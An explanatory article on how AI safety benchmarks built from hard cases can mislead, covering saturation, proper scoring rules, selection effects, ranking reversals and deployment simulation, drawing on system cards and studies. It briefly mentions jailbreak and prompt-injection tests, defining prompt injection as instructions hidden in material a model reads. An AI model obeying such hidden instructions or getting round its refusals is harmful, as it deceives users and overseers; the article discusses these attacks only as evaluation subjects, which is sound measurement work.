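# Ranking AI models on selected hard cases: when safety scores mislead, and what proper scoring rules and weighting can repair

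## What are hard-case scores and proper scoring rules?

AI developers test their models for safety before release and publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards. A typical test gives a language model a long list of requests, many of them for things the developer forbids, such as hateful text or advice on self-harm, and counts how often the model gives a response it should have withheld. Readers then compare models by that count. Many published tests now use a *hard-case set*, a collection of items chosen because they were difficult, dangerous or known to have caused failures. These tests leave out ordinary requests, including ordinary forbidden ones. A model's average on a hard-case set is its *hard-case score*.

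*Proper scoring rules* come from weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains, so meteorologists needed a way to grade stated probabilities over many days. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. These rules are relevant to hard-case scores because a decision to release a model depends on how likely it is to fail, and people often read a hard-case score as if it measured that probability.

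### From responses to one number

A safety test starts with items, which may be single requests or whole conversations. The model responds to each, and a judge (a person or, more often now, another language model) decides what mark the response gets. In a pass-fail test there are two marks, acceptable and unacceptable, and the score is the share of responses that got one of them. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of reasoning models across languages, gives the usual formula for the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that draw a disallowed response:

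$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, and $I_i$ is 1 if the response to request $i$ fulfils its malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses. In that paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether each response meaningfully complies. Searching for stock refusal phrases would take less compute, but it would count a response that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions as a refusal. The formula has no value for a partial answer, so the judge has to score it 0 or 1.

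A graded test records more detail than a pass-fail test by giving each response one of several ordered levels, such as a severity from 1 to 5. Averaging these levels requires deciding how much worse a 5 is than a 4, which a pass-fail test avoids by treating all failures alike. Some developers use a continuous score instead. OpenAI scored responses for their degree of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the newer gpt-5-main.

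A single set of judged responses can give several scores. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on a set of Chinese-language safety questions. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave unsafe responses 11.06% of the time, MiniMax-M2.5 12.91% and Kimi-K2.5 28.43%. Counting only violations that a user could readily act on lowers these rates to 4.24%, 5.88% and 18.55%. Refusal rates put the four models in a different order. The refusal rate also covers every response, while the unsafe rate leaves out those whose safety was in dispute.

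### Why developers moved to harder sets

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with prompts meant to draw out content that its policy forbids, and classifiers and human analysts marked the output, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). By August 2025, OpenAI was reporting that its recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of such prompts and that the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes", a condition usually called saturation.

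OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes saturation easy to see because it has results for the same four models on the standard set and on its harder replacement, the Production Benchmarks. The four are the two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The figures are the share of responses that the judge did not find unsafe.

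| Category | Set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, violent | standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Illicit, violent | harder | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
| Illicit, non-violent | standard | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| Illicit, non-violent | harder | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Sexual content, minors | standard | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
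| Sexual content, minors | harder | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.939 |

On requests for violent illicit help, all four models score perfectly on the standard set, but the best and worst are 21 points apart on the harder set. The gap probably reflects more than difficulty, because the harder set consists largely of conversations with many turns, which the standard set mostly left out.

The statistical case for harder items is simple. Suppose one model fails on 0.4% of standard items and another on 0.2%. On a thousand items that is about four failures against two, and a little luck can wipe out or reverse the difference. If the same two models fail on 30% and 15% of a harder set, the gap is 150 items and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. (Nothing guarantees that the hard set will put the two models in the same order as ordinary requests would; rankings can reverse.)

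A test with scores near 100% is not necessarily saturated, though, because it can still separate two models if it has enough items and enough remaining failures. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of rule-breaking requests, against 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, and described the improvement as slight. But the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%, and the margins of error (0.29 and 0.43 points) do not overlap. Anthropic has nevertheless moved toward harder tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) includes "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards.

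Harder test sets also become too easy as models improve. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replaced its test of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Six months later, it dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The later card also warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because policies, judges and data all change. A hard-case score of 0.85 may therefore reflect quite different behaviour from one year to the next.

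### Three ways of choosing cases

"Hard" can refer to several different methods of selection, and they have different consequences for the average.

Sometimes the evaluator selects cases by a feature that anyone could know before any model responds, such as the topic of a request or the harm a bad response could do. For example, Anthropic tests Claude Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. Because the evaluator can use the same feature to classify new requests, the average score describes a recognisable class of requests, provided the items resemble the requests of that class that users send. In practice, evaluators rarely select by such features alone. The GPT-4 team chose high-risk areas, but also areas where it was already working on the model's behaviour, and it presumably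 had some idea of where the model was weak.

Selecting items by difficulty requires a reference model, whose failures decide which items are included. OpenAI's current Production Benchmarks were built this way. The August 2025 cards described the conversations as representative of production data (real user traffic) and noted that the set was designed to be challenging. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) instead described them as "representative of challenging examples from production data". The company added that it had built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Some of the longer conversations contain bad replies from past models in their earlier turns.

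A fairness test in the GPT-5.4 card uses more than 600 prompts on which its reference model, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. OpenAI estimates that these prompts are ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten before reporting it. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, but it assumes that the factor of ten holds for every model, including those whose weaknesses differ from GPT-4o-mini's.

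Selection on outcomes means choosing which cases to score after seeing how they turned out. An evaluator does this when they collect the conversations in which a model did harm and then ask which risk forecast was higher for those conversations. The public tends to judge forecasters the same way. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that public evaluation of forecasts often begins only after an extreme event has happened, and that after the financial crisis of 2007–08 people attributed superior ability to the economists who had predicted it.

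Whether a set of prompts was selected for difficulty or on outcomes depends on the model being tested. The fairness prompts were selected on outcomes for GPT-4o-mini, because its own bad responses led to their inclusion, but for GPT-5.4 they are just difficult prompts. A table that compares the reference model with a new one therefore mixes the two methods, and puts the reference model at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ordinary behaviour. The same happens on a larger scale in the Astra card's jailbreak tests, where attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores are expected and do not represent their performance on real traffic.

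Developers do not yet follow a common standard for describing any of this. Consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST that sought comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026.

### Scoring a stated probability

A risk forecast is a stated probability that a failure or harmful outcome will occur. To grade one, a scoring rule $S(x, y)$ assigns a penalty to a forecast $x$ once the outcome $y$ is known, with $y = 1$ for a failure and $y = 0$ for none. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines the rule as proper if, whenever the true probability is $p$,

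$$\mathbb{E}[S(p, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(x, Y)] \quad \text{for every forecast } x.$$

The rule is strictly proper if $x = p$ is the only forecast that reaches the minimum. A forecaster who believes $p$ therefore can't expect to do better by reporting anything else, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes as "honesty is the best policy".

The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score, $(x - y)^2$, and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, though some papers flip the sign so that higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952, and McCarthy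 first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

Take a model that has a true chance of 0.2 of failing on some item. A forecast $x$ costs $(1-x)^2$ if the failure happens and $x^2$ if it does not, so the expected Brier score is

$$0.2(1-x)^2 + 0.8x^2 = 0.16 + (x - 0.2)^2.$$

The 0.16 is unavoidable because the outcome itself is uncertain. The second term is the penalty for reporting something other than 0.2. The table gives both scores for a few forecasts, using natural logarithms.

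| Forecast of failure | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 (the truth) | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both columns are lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, but the two scores penalize false reassurance very differently. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0 from one of 0.01, while the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 if the failure then happens.

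It is easy to write a rule that looks reasonable but is not proper. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, $|x - y|$, the expected penalty in this example is $0.2 + 0.6x$. The expected penalty is 0.32 for the honest forecast of 0.2 and only 0.20 for a forecast of 0, so a developer graded this way would do best to report no risk.

Another natural rule checks only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of one half. It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0, 0.01 and 0.2 all get the same expected penalty. Most safety failures have probabilities well under one half, and on those the rule gives a careful forecaster the same score as one who always forecasts zero.

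### Frequencies and forecasts

A pass-fail test produces a frequency. If a model fails 40 of 200 items, its failure rate is 0.2. A proper scoring rule grades stated probabilities, so it can't be applied to this result without a forecast. Suppose that before the test one forecaster gave every item a 0.2 probability of failure. Her Brier score would be 0.16. A second forecaster gave a probability of 0.4 to each of a particular hundred items and 0 to the rest, and all 40 failures fell in that hundred. His score would be 0.12. Lower Brier scores are better, and his is lower because he knew more about where the model would fail, although its failure rate is the same. A forecaster who gave every item a probability of 0 would score 0.2, so the ordinary failure rate is also the Brier score of someone who was certain that the model would never fail.

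Developers occasionally publish something close to a forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. From this it estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, before counting any other safeguards. That is a failure probability of about one in 2,100 for a typical output. Somebody could grade this estimate after launch by labelling a sample of real outputs and applying either rule. The sample would have to include outputs that did not violate the policy, because a proper rule stops being proper if the grader keeps only the failures.

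## How can the better model score worse on the hard cases?

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts in a pass-fail test. A fails 20 and B fails 40, including 5 that A also fails, so A scores 98% and B scores 96%. An evaluator who wants a harder test then keeps only the 20 prompts that A failed. On these, A scores 0%, while B fails only the 5 shared prompts and scores 75%.

This is a *ranking reversal*, in which A beats B under one choice of cases, weights or scoring rule but loses to it under another. The models were the same for both scores, but the evaluator stopped counting 980 prompts, which included 35 of B's 40 failures.

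Other ways of picking hard prompts from the same results give other answers.

| Prompts scored | Number | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 98% | 96% |
| A's failures | 20 | 0% | 75% |
| B's failures | 40 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Failures of either model | 55 | 64% | 27% |

Scoring only B's failures keeps the right order but widens the lead from 2 points to 87.5. The set in the last row contains every prompt that at least one of the two models failed. Selecting prompts this way can't reverse the models' order, because both passed every prompt left out, so the set includes all of each model's failures. That guarantee covers only the models whose failures were used to build the set. If a third model, C, failed 30 prompts, all of which A and B passed, it would score 97% overall, between the other two, but 100% on the 55 "hard" prompts.

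### The covariance formula

In the example, A's failures decided outright which prompts to keep. Selection is often looser than that. An item has some chance of entering the set, which may depend on how often a reference model failed it, on its topic, or on whether a reviewer happened to flag it. Let $p$ be the probability that a model passes an item and $s$ the probability that the item enters the hard-case set, and write $E$ for an average over the whole pool of items. The hard-case score $H$ is the expected number of passes in the set divided by the expected size of the set:

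$$H = \frac{E[ps]}{E[s]}.$$

The covariance of $p$ and $s$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, $\text{Cov}(p,s) = E[ps] - E[p]\,E[s]$. Substituting for $E[ps]$ gives

$$H = E[p] + \frac{\text{Cov}(p,s)}{E[s]}.$$

The first term is the overall pass rate, and the second is the shift that selection causes. The shift is negative when the evaluator tends to pick items that the model fails, and zero when selection is unrelated to the model's chance of passing, as in a random sample. Because the covariance is divided by $E[s]$, selecting a small set can shift the score a lot. An evaluator who keeps 2% of the pool multiplies the covariance by fifty.

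The formula assumes that the model gives new answers to the selected items. If the evaluator instead reuses the responses that decided the selection, $p$ is the recorded result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Now take two models with $E[p_A] > E[p_B]$, so that A is better overall. B comes out ahead on the hard-case set when $H_B > H_A$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(p_B - p_A,\ s)}{E[s]} > E[p_A] - E[p_B].$$

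The right-hand side is A's overall lead. The left-hand side measures how strongly the evaluator favoured items on which B does better than A. In the example, $E[s]$ is 0.02. A's covariance is $0 - 0.98 \times 0.02 = -0.0196$. Dividing by 0.02 gives a shift of $-0.98$, which takes A from 98% to 0%. B passes 15 of the selected prompts, so its covariance is $0.015 - 0.96 \times 0.02 = -0.0042$. Its shift is $-0.21$, which takes it from 96% to 75%. The two shifts differ by 0.77, far more than A's lead of 0.02.

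The same condition is easier to use when it is written in terms of failures. Call the share of a model's failures that land in the hard-case set its capture rate, $c$. Then B wins on the hard-case set when

$$\frac{c_A}{c_B} > \frac{\text{B's overall failure rate}}{\text{A's overall failure rate}}.$$

B fails twice as often as A, so A scores worse on the hard set only if the set captures A's failures at more than twice the rate it captures B's. Selecting the cases A failed captures all 20 of A's failures and 5 of B's 40, so it captures A's failures at eight times the rate of B's.

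A much milder imbalance is enough, and neither A nor B has to be the reference model. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 prompts that an older relative of A failed. A's weaknesses resemble its relative's, so the set contains 14 of A's 20 failures but only 12 of B's 40. A scores 86% and B scores 88%. A reader who saw only these scores would have no reason to suspect a problem, because neither looks extreme and the evaluator didn't use either model to choose the prompts.

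### Failures that were partly bad luck

Language models usually give somewhat different responses to the same prompt on different runs, so a recorded failure depends partly on the prompt and partly on chance. Suppose a model fails each of 100 borderline prompts a fifth of the time. On one run it fails about 20 of them, give or take four. If the unchanged model runs again on those 20, it has a four-in-five chance of passing each, so it passes about 16. Its score on the "hard" prompts rises from 0% to 80%. It would also fail about 16 of the 80 prompts it passed the first time, but the score omits those failures because those prompts aren't in the hard set.

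Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*: a group chosen for extreme results will, on average, give less extreme results the next time. It is especially likely to mislead a developer who collects a model's failures, trains a fix and then reruns the same prompts. Even a fix that did nothing would appear to repair 80% of the failures here. The developer can control for this by rerunning the old model too and crediting the fix only with the difference between the two models' results.

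If a model also has prompts that it always fails, the rerun separates them from the borderline ones, which a single run can't do. With 10 such prompts added to the 100 borderline ones, which the model fails a fifth of the time, it fails about 30 prompts in the first run and passes about 16 of those, or 53%, in the second.

Luck may also explain some or all of a reversal. In the opening example, 20 failures is the expected number if A fails each of 100 borderline prompts 20% of the time and never fails the other 900. A would then score about 80% on a fresh run of the 20 prompts it failed, against B's 75%, and the reversal would disappear. If A instead fails those 20 prompts reliably, the recorded results would be the same, but A would score 0% again on the fresh run.

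In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) measured how large the effect can be in practice by auditing SkillsBench, a benchmark for *agent skills*, which are folders of instructions that a coding agent can load for a particular kind of task. SkillsBench runs each task with and without the relevant skill and compares the pass rates. Some tasks appear to go worse with the skill, and several researchers have proposed dropping skills on that basis. Zhang and Long reanalysed 7,554 public runs in 1,421 cells, where a cell is one agent set-up on one task, with at most three runs per condition. On average, skills raised the score by 18.7 points, but 169 cells showed a loss.

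To find out how much of the loss was real, they took the 1,202 cells with at least two runs per condition and set aside one run from each condition. They used the remaining runs to select cells, then checked those cells' results on the held-out runs. They repeated the split 2,000 times and averaged the results.

| How the cells were chosen | Effect of the skill on the runs used for choosing | Effect on held-out runs | 95% interval |
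|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did well without the skill (at least 0.8) | −16.1 points | −0.5 points | −4.0 to +3.1 |
| Skill appeared to do harm | −56.2 points | −9.9 points | −16.8 to −2.7 |

In the first row, skills improve results by 18.7 points across all the cells but appear to worsen them by 16.1 points in the cells chosen because the agent had done well without the skill. Almost all of this apparent harm vanished on fresh runs. Cells entered the group partly because their runs without the skill had happened to succeed, so fresh runs would tend to do worse even without the skill.

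In the second row, a loss of 9.9 points remained on held-out runs, and its interval excludes zero, so these cells are not pure noise. Zhang and Long warn that the ratio of 9.9 to 56.2 shouldn't be read as the share of the harm that was real, because the group mixes cells with different effects and each held-out comparison rests on a single pair of runs. They also reanalysed old runs, and had already seen all of them when they settled some of the thresholds.

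Zhang and Long use a simple calculation to show how noise can mislead an evaluator. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. Three runs without the skill will all pass with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.34$. A rule that skips the skill when the agent already does well will then skip it and record a score of 1.0, although the true rate is still 0.7. This raises the average measured score by about 10 points ($0.34 \times 0.3$) without any real improvement. On the real logs, a rule of this type seemed to beat always loading the skill by 2.9 points. When Zhang and Long shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the rule still gained 4.5 points. On held-out runs it gained 0.1 points.

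The easy protection is to choose the cases using one set of runs and score on another. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) splits the runs by date, using past runs to choose a subset of coding tasks and only strictly later runs to evaluate it. In one of its datasets, which covers several models, one run solved the task and the other failed it on 21% of the tasks, averaged over pairs of runs. Some of those differences presumably come from the models rather than from luck.

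Choosing and scoring on separate runs removes the luck but leaves any lasting difference between the models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on Llama 3 and on its successor, Llama 3.1, two small open models from Meta. Ten runs per question average out most of the luck. Llama 3.1 was better overall by 1.6 points. Cacioli set aside the questions that both models always got wrong or both always got right, then looked for changes too large to be noise. Among the 454 remaining questions on which Llama 3 had scored 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among the 187 on which it had scored 80% or more, 105 got worse and none improved.

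An evaluator who built a hard-case set from Llama 3's weak questions would therefore see a great improvement and no losses. Part of this is arithmetic, since accuracy on a question can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Excluding every question that both models always answered correctly also makes the proportions look worse than they are. But Cacioli found patterns in the changes that regression to the mean doesn't predict. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, whereas the newer of two Qwen models did worse in law.

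He also checked what a single run per question would have shown for the Llama pair. A single run missed 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged as changed had not reliably changed. A hard-case set based on one run will have both kinds of error.

### Filtering against a single reference model

Researchers on language understanding met these problems some years before safety evaluators did, because their benchmarks saturated earlier. One popular response was *adversarial filtering*, in which benchmark makers use a reference model to find the easy items and then discard them. Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how this affects rankings in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used four datasets and 18 models, each of which served both as a reference model and as a model under test. Two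 of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The other two consist of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

The filter adapts an algorithm called AFLite. The reference model represents every item as a list of numbers. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, using only those numbers, and each classifier predicts the answers to the test items. If enough classifiers get an item right, the algorithm removes it as easy. It repeats the process with the remaining training data until few items are left to remove. The reference model never answers the items itself, so "hard" means something like "hard to answer correctly from this model's representation of the text".

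The filter made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest reference model, none scored above 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. On the two common-sense datasets, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong reference models scrambled the ranking badly.

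Phang and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the filter is unfair to some models, or because it leaves so little signal that chance decides the order. The second explanation probably accounts for much of it. After strong reference models filtered MNLI and SNLI, the scores bunched between about 35% and 45%. With eighteen models spread over ten points, the average gap between neighbouring models is about 0.6 points, or six items in a thousand.

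More direct evidence of unfairness comes from tests in which the reference model and the tested model shared a pretrained base. No model rose in the ranking, and all fell several places except the weakest, which had no room to fall. The researchers had trained the tested version separately from the version that did the filtering, so the drops weren't just the result of retesting a model on its own recorded failures. Models built on the same base evidently share some blind spots. In the formula, a shared base raises the tested model's capture rate and leaves the other models' rates unchanged.

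Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in tests where people, rather than an algorithm, wrote items to fool a particular model. One of these, ANLI, targeted RoBERTa-Large in its second and third rounds. Most models did no better than chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large did much worse than chance. Only two of the target models were available for testing, so they don't draw strong conclusions.

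They also found that the stronger the reference model, the less the labellers had agreed about the items that survived its filter. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets include only items on which at least three agreed. The surviving items might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study's results don't show which.

Suppose 10 items in a pool of 1,000 have the wrong label, and a strong reference model makes 10 real mistakes on the other 990. It is marked wrong on 20 items, which become the hard-case set. The wrong labels are 1% of the pool but half of the hard-case set, and a perfect model would score zero on that half. Safety tests can have the same problem wherever reasonable people would dispute the judge's verdict.

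These models are all long obsolete. They had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of them classified text rather than writing it. But the main result has a close parallel from 2026. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges and tested whether a model could find the right answer from the wording of the four options, with the question hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov presented each item to Haiku with the options in eight random orders and removed the items it got right five or more times.

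With the question hidden, Haiku's score fell to 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, so the exam was clean when judged by Haiku. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, still got 51.5% of them right. The filter had made the items hard for Haiku, but many were still easy for a more capable model.

The filter also picked up something general, since items that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others. With the question hidden, eleven of twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on the items it threw out, clearly above their scores on the items it kept. Of eighteen other models from eight vendors, only four could still find a sizeable number of answers in the cleaned set once Ovcharov had corrected for habits such as always choosing the first option. But the exceptions were concentrated in the strongest models, the ones people most want to compare.

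### Building the set from every tested model's errors

An evaluator hoping not to favour any model might build the hard set from the failures of all the models being compared. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one of their hard sets this way in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which tested seven language models as judges. Each item showed the judge a question and two answers, one containing a planted error, and asked which answer was better. The full set had 2,092 basic items, a quarter with each of four kinds of error. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so Li and colleagues made a hard subset from the 245 items that at least one of the seven had got wrong.

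This case matches the last row of the table at the start of the section, where the ranking of the two models was safe. It would be safe here too if the scores came from the same verdicts that chose the items, but they only partly do. The filter used only verdicts given when the correct answer came first, while the scores for each kind of error average over both answer orders. If a judge went wrong only when the answers were swapped, that error could fall outside the subset and no longer count against the judge.

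The effect appears in the results for omissions, where the flawed answer leaves out an essential condition or exception. On the full set, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 93% of these errors and ranked fifth of seven, though the top five were within two points of each other. On the hard subset, it ranked first with 70.5%. That subset has only 39 omission items, and the model's 95% interval runs from 56% to 83%, so its first place is weak evidence that it catches hard omissions better than the others.

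The mix of errors also changed. Invented facts made up a quarter of the full set and 62% of the hard subset, while reversed logic fell from a quarter to 6.5%, so an overall score on the subset largely measures how well a judge spots invented facts. The weakest judges were mainly responsible for this shift. GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of invented facts on the full set, against 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the items it missed were enough to fill much of the subset. On the subset, the two scored 12.5% and 92.4%, widening the gap from 30 points to 80.

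Li and colleagues recognise that selecting on the judges' own errors is circular, and they built a second hard set to get around it. They took a sample of about 288 items and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to make them harder, by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one. This worked for 139 items. No judge's mistakes decided which items went in. (Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the seven judges, which is a possible source of bias, although it finished only third.)

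Sonnet trailed Haiku by 11.3 points on omissions in the first subset but led by 3.4 on the constructed set, a lead well within the margin of error. The original gap is probably real but smaller than it looked in the first subset, since Haiku also led by 7 points on the 523 omission items of the full set. The constructed set has just 30 omission items, which is probably too few to detect the gap.

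On the constructed set, the best judge overall was not the best at catching every kind of error. Sonnet came first overall with 76.3% but caught 36.7% of omissions. GPT-4o-mini came last overall with 51.1% but caught 51.7% of omissions, the second-best result. Testing only for omissions would reverse their order. This would not be selecting on outcomes, because the kind of error is known before any judge sees the item. Such reversals come from the models' different strengths, not from a mistake in the testing.

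### When the order survives

If A is at least as likely as B to pass each item, and both models answer the selected items afresh, then A's expected score is at least as high as B's on any subset, however the evaluator chose it. Failures that all models share also make a reversal less likely, because a set made of them lowers every model's score. But one real model is seldom at least as good as another on every item. Even between Llama 3 and its direct successor, Cacioli counted 321 questions on which performance had reliably improved and 270 on which it had reliably got worse.

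A large gap between the models also helps preserve their ranking, if the gap is measured as the ratio of failure rates rather than the difference in points. Models scoring 98% and 96% have a failure ratio of 2. Models scoring 60% and 45% are further apart in points, but their failure ratio is only 55 to 40, or about 1.4, so a smaller imbalance in capture rates would reverse them. No gap is large enough if the evaluator scores the better model on its own recorded failures, since it gets 0% there whatever the other model does.

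The remaining condition is that the reference model is unrelated to the ranked models, so that it captures each model's failures at about the same rate. Choosing a reference model from a different company doesn't guarantee this, because companies may train their models on similar data. A developer that builds its set from the failures of its own earlier models, as OpenAI does, has a related reference model by design. Phang and colleagues recommend testing against a wide range of models and never using the reference model to measure how hard a set is. They also suggest filtering with a varied group of reference models, though this would cost more and wouldn't stop the filter from favouring items with disputed labels. If the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection, reweighting can also undo some of the distortion.

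*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on images and text together, is an example of selection that barely changed the ranking. It cut a pool of 23,250 items to 7,262, removing items that models could answer through shortcuts that hardly used the image, and items that had become too easy to separate models. The average score of 27 models dropped by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.98 (1 would be an identical order), the top three stayed the same, and 25 of the 27 models moved by at most two places. The gap between the top five and the bottom five widened from 26.9 points to 32.3.

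This fits the conditions above, since the models were far apart to begin with and removing items that every model passes cannot change their order. But a high rank correlation over 27 widely spread models is weak evidence about the order of two models with similar scores, and a buyer or regulator usually has to choose between models with similar scores. Two of the models in *MMGist* both scored 69.6% on the full pool and finished 2.8 points apart after the filtering.

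The same pair of test sets can also preserve one ranking and reverse another. Li and colleagues ran their seven judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct verdicts, and on JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version that adds material designed to exploit the judges' biases. The share of items on which a judge picks the right answer whichever answer comes first fell by 30.7 points on average, but the seven judges stayed in the same order. On reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Llama-3.3-70B by 70.4% to 54.6% on the ordinary version. Subtracting the reported drops for the harder version leaves Haiku with 23.6% and Llama with 38.2%.

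## Do hard-case scores predict behaviour in ordinary use?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, its system card reported the model's scores on two tests. One used the Production Benchmarks, the company's hard-case set, and the other used an *ordinary-use sample*, meaning items that resemble the requests a deployed model receives. OpenAI also ran both tests on the previous model in the series, GPT-5.2 Thinking, so readers can compare how the two tests rank the models in each category. Each score is the share of replies that an automated grader did not flag as violating OpenAI's content policy.

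| Category | Hard cases, GPT-5.2 | Hard cases, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary use, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary use, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.810 | 0.790 | 99.9441% | 99.9534% |
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.943 | 99.9729% | 99.9799% |
| Sexual | 0.961 | 0.933 | 99.9405% | 99.9529% |
| Sexual/minors | 0.991 | 0.966 | 99.9928% | 99.9950% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.979 | 0.971 | 99.9802% | 99.9771% |
| Violence | 0.909 | 0.831 | 99.9892% | 99.9867% |
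| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.923 | 1.000 | 99.9874% | 99.9899% |
| Self-harm | 0.953 | 0.987 | 99.9964% | 99.9973% |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0000% | 99.9991% |

In the first four categories, GPT-5.4 does worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard cases but better in the ordinary-use sample. In the next four, both tests rank the models the same way, with GPT-5.4 worse on violent wrongdoing and violence, and better on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. In extremism, both models had perfect hard-case scores, so the hard cases could not show that GPT-5.4 did slightly worse in the ordinary-use sample.

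These reversals are weak evidence on their own. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 on the hard cases. It found statistically significant changes only in non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm, and both were improvements. The ordinary-use table has no margins of error, and its differences are tiny. GPT-5.4's advantage ranges from about 2 fewer violations per 100,000 replies for sexual content involving minors to about 12 fewer for other sexual content.

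Two of the four reversals disappeared in a new run. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported new hard-case scores for both models. GPT-5.4's scores for hate and sexual/minors were unchanged, but GPT-5.2's fell to 0.927 and 0.948, which put GPT-5.4 ahead on both. OpenAI says that it tests the latest versions of its older models and that scores vary somewhat.

### How OpenAI replays past conversations

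The ordinary-use figures come from a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, in which the new model rewrites the old model's replies in past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared the method's forecasts with how three OpenAI models behaved after release.

The researchers randomly choose which replies to rewrite, and the new model sees only the conversation before each one. An automated audit searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks each reply against a fixed description of every tracked category. The share of replies it marks as violations is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way.

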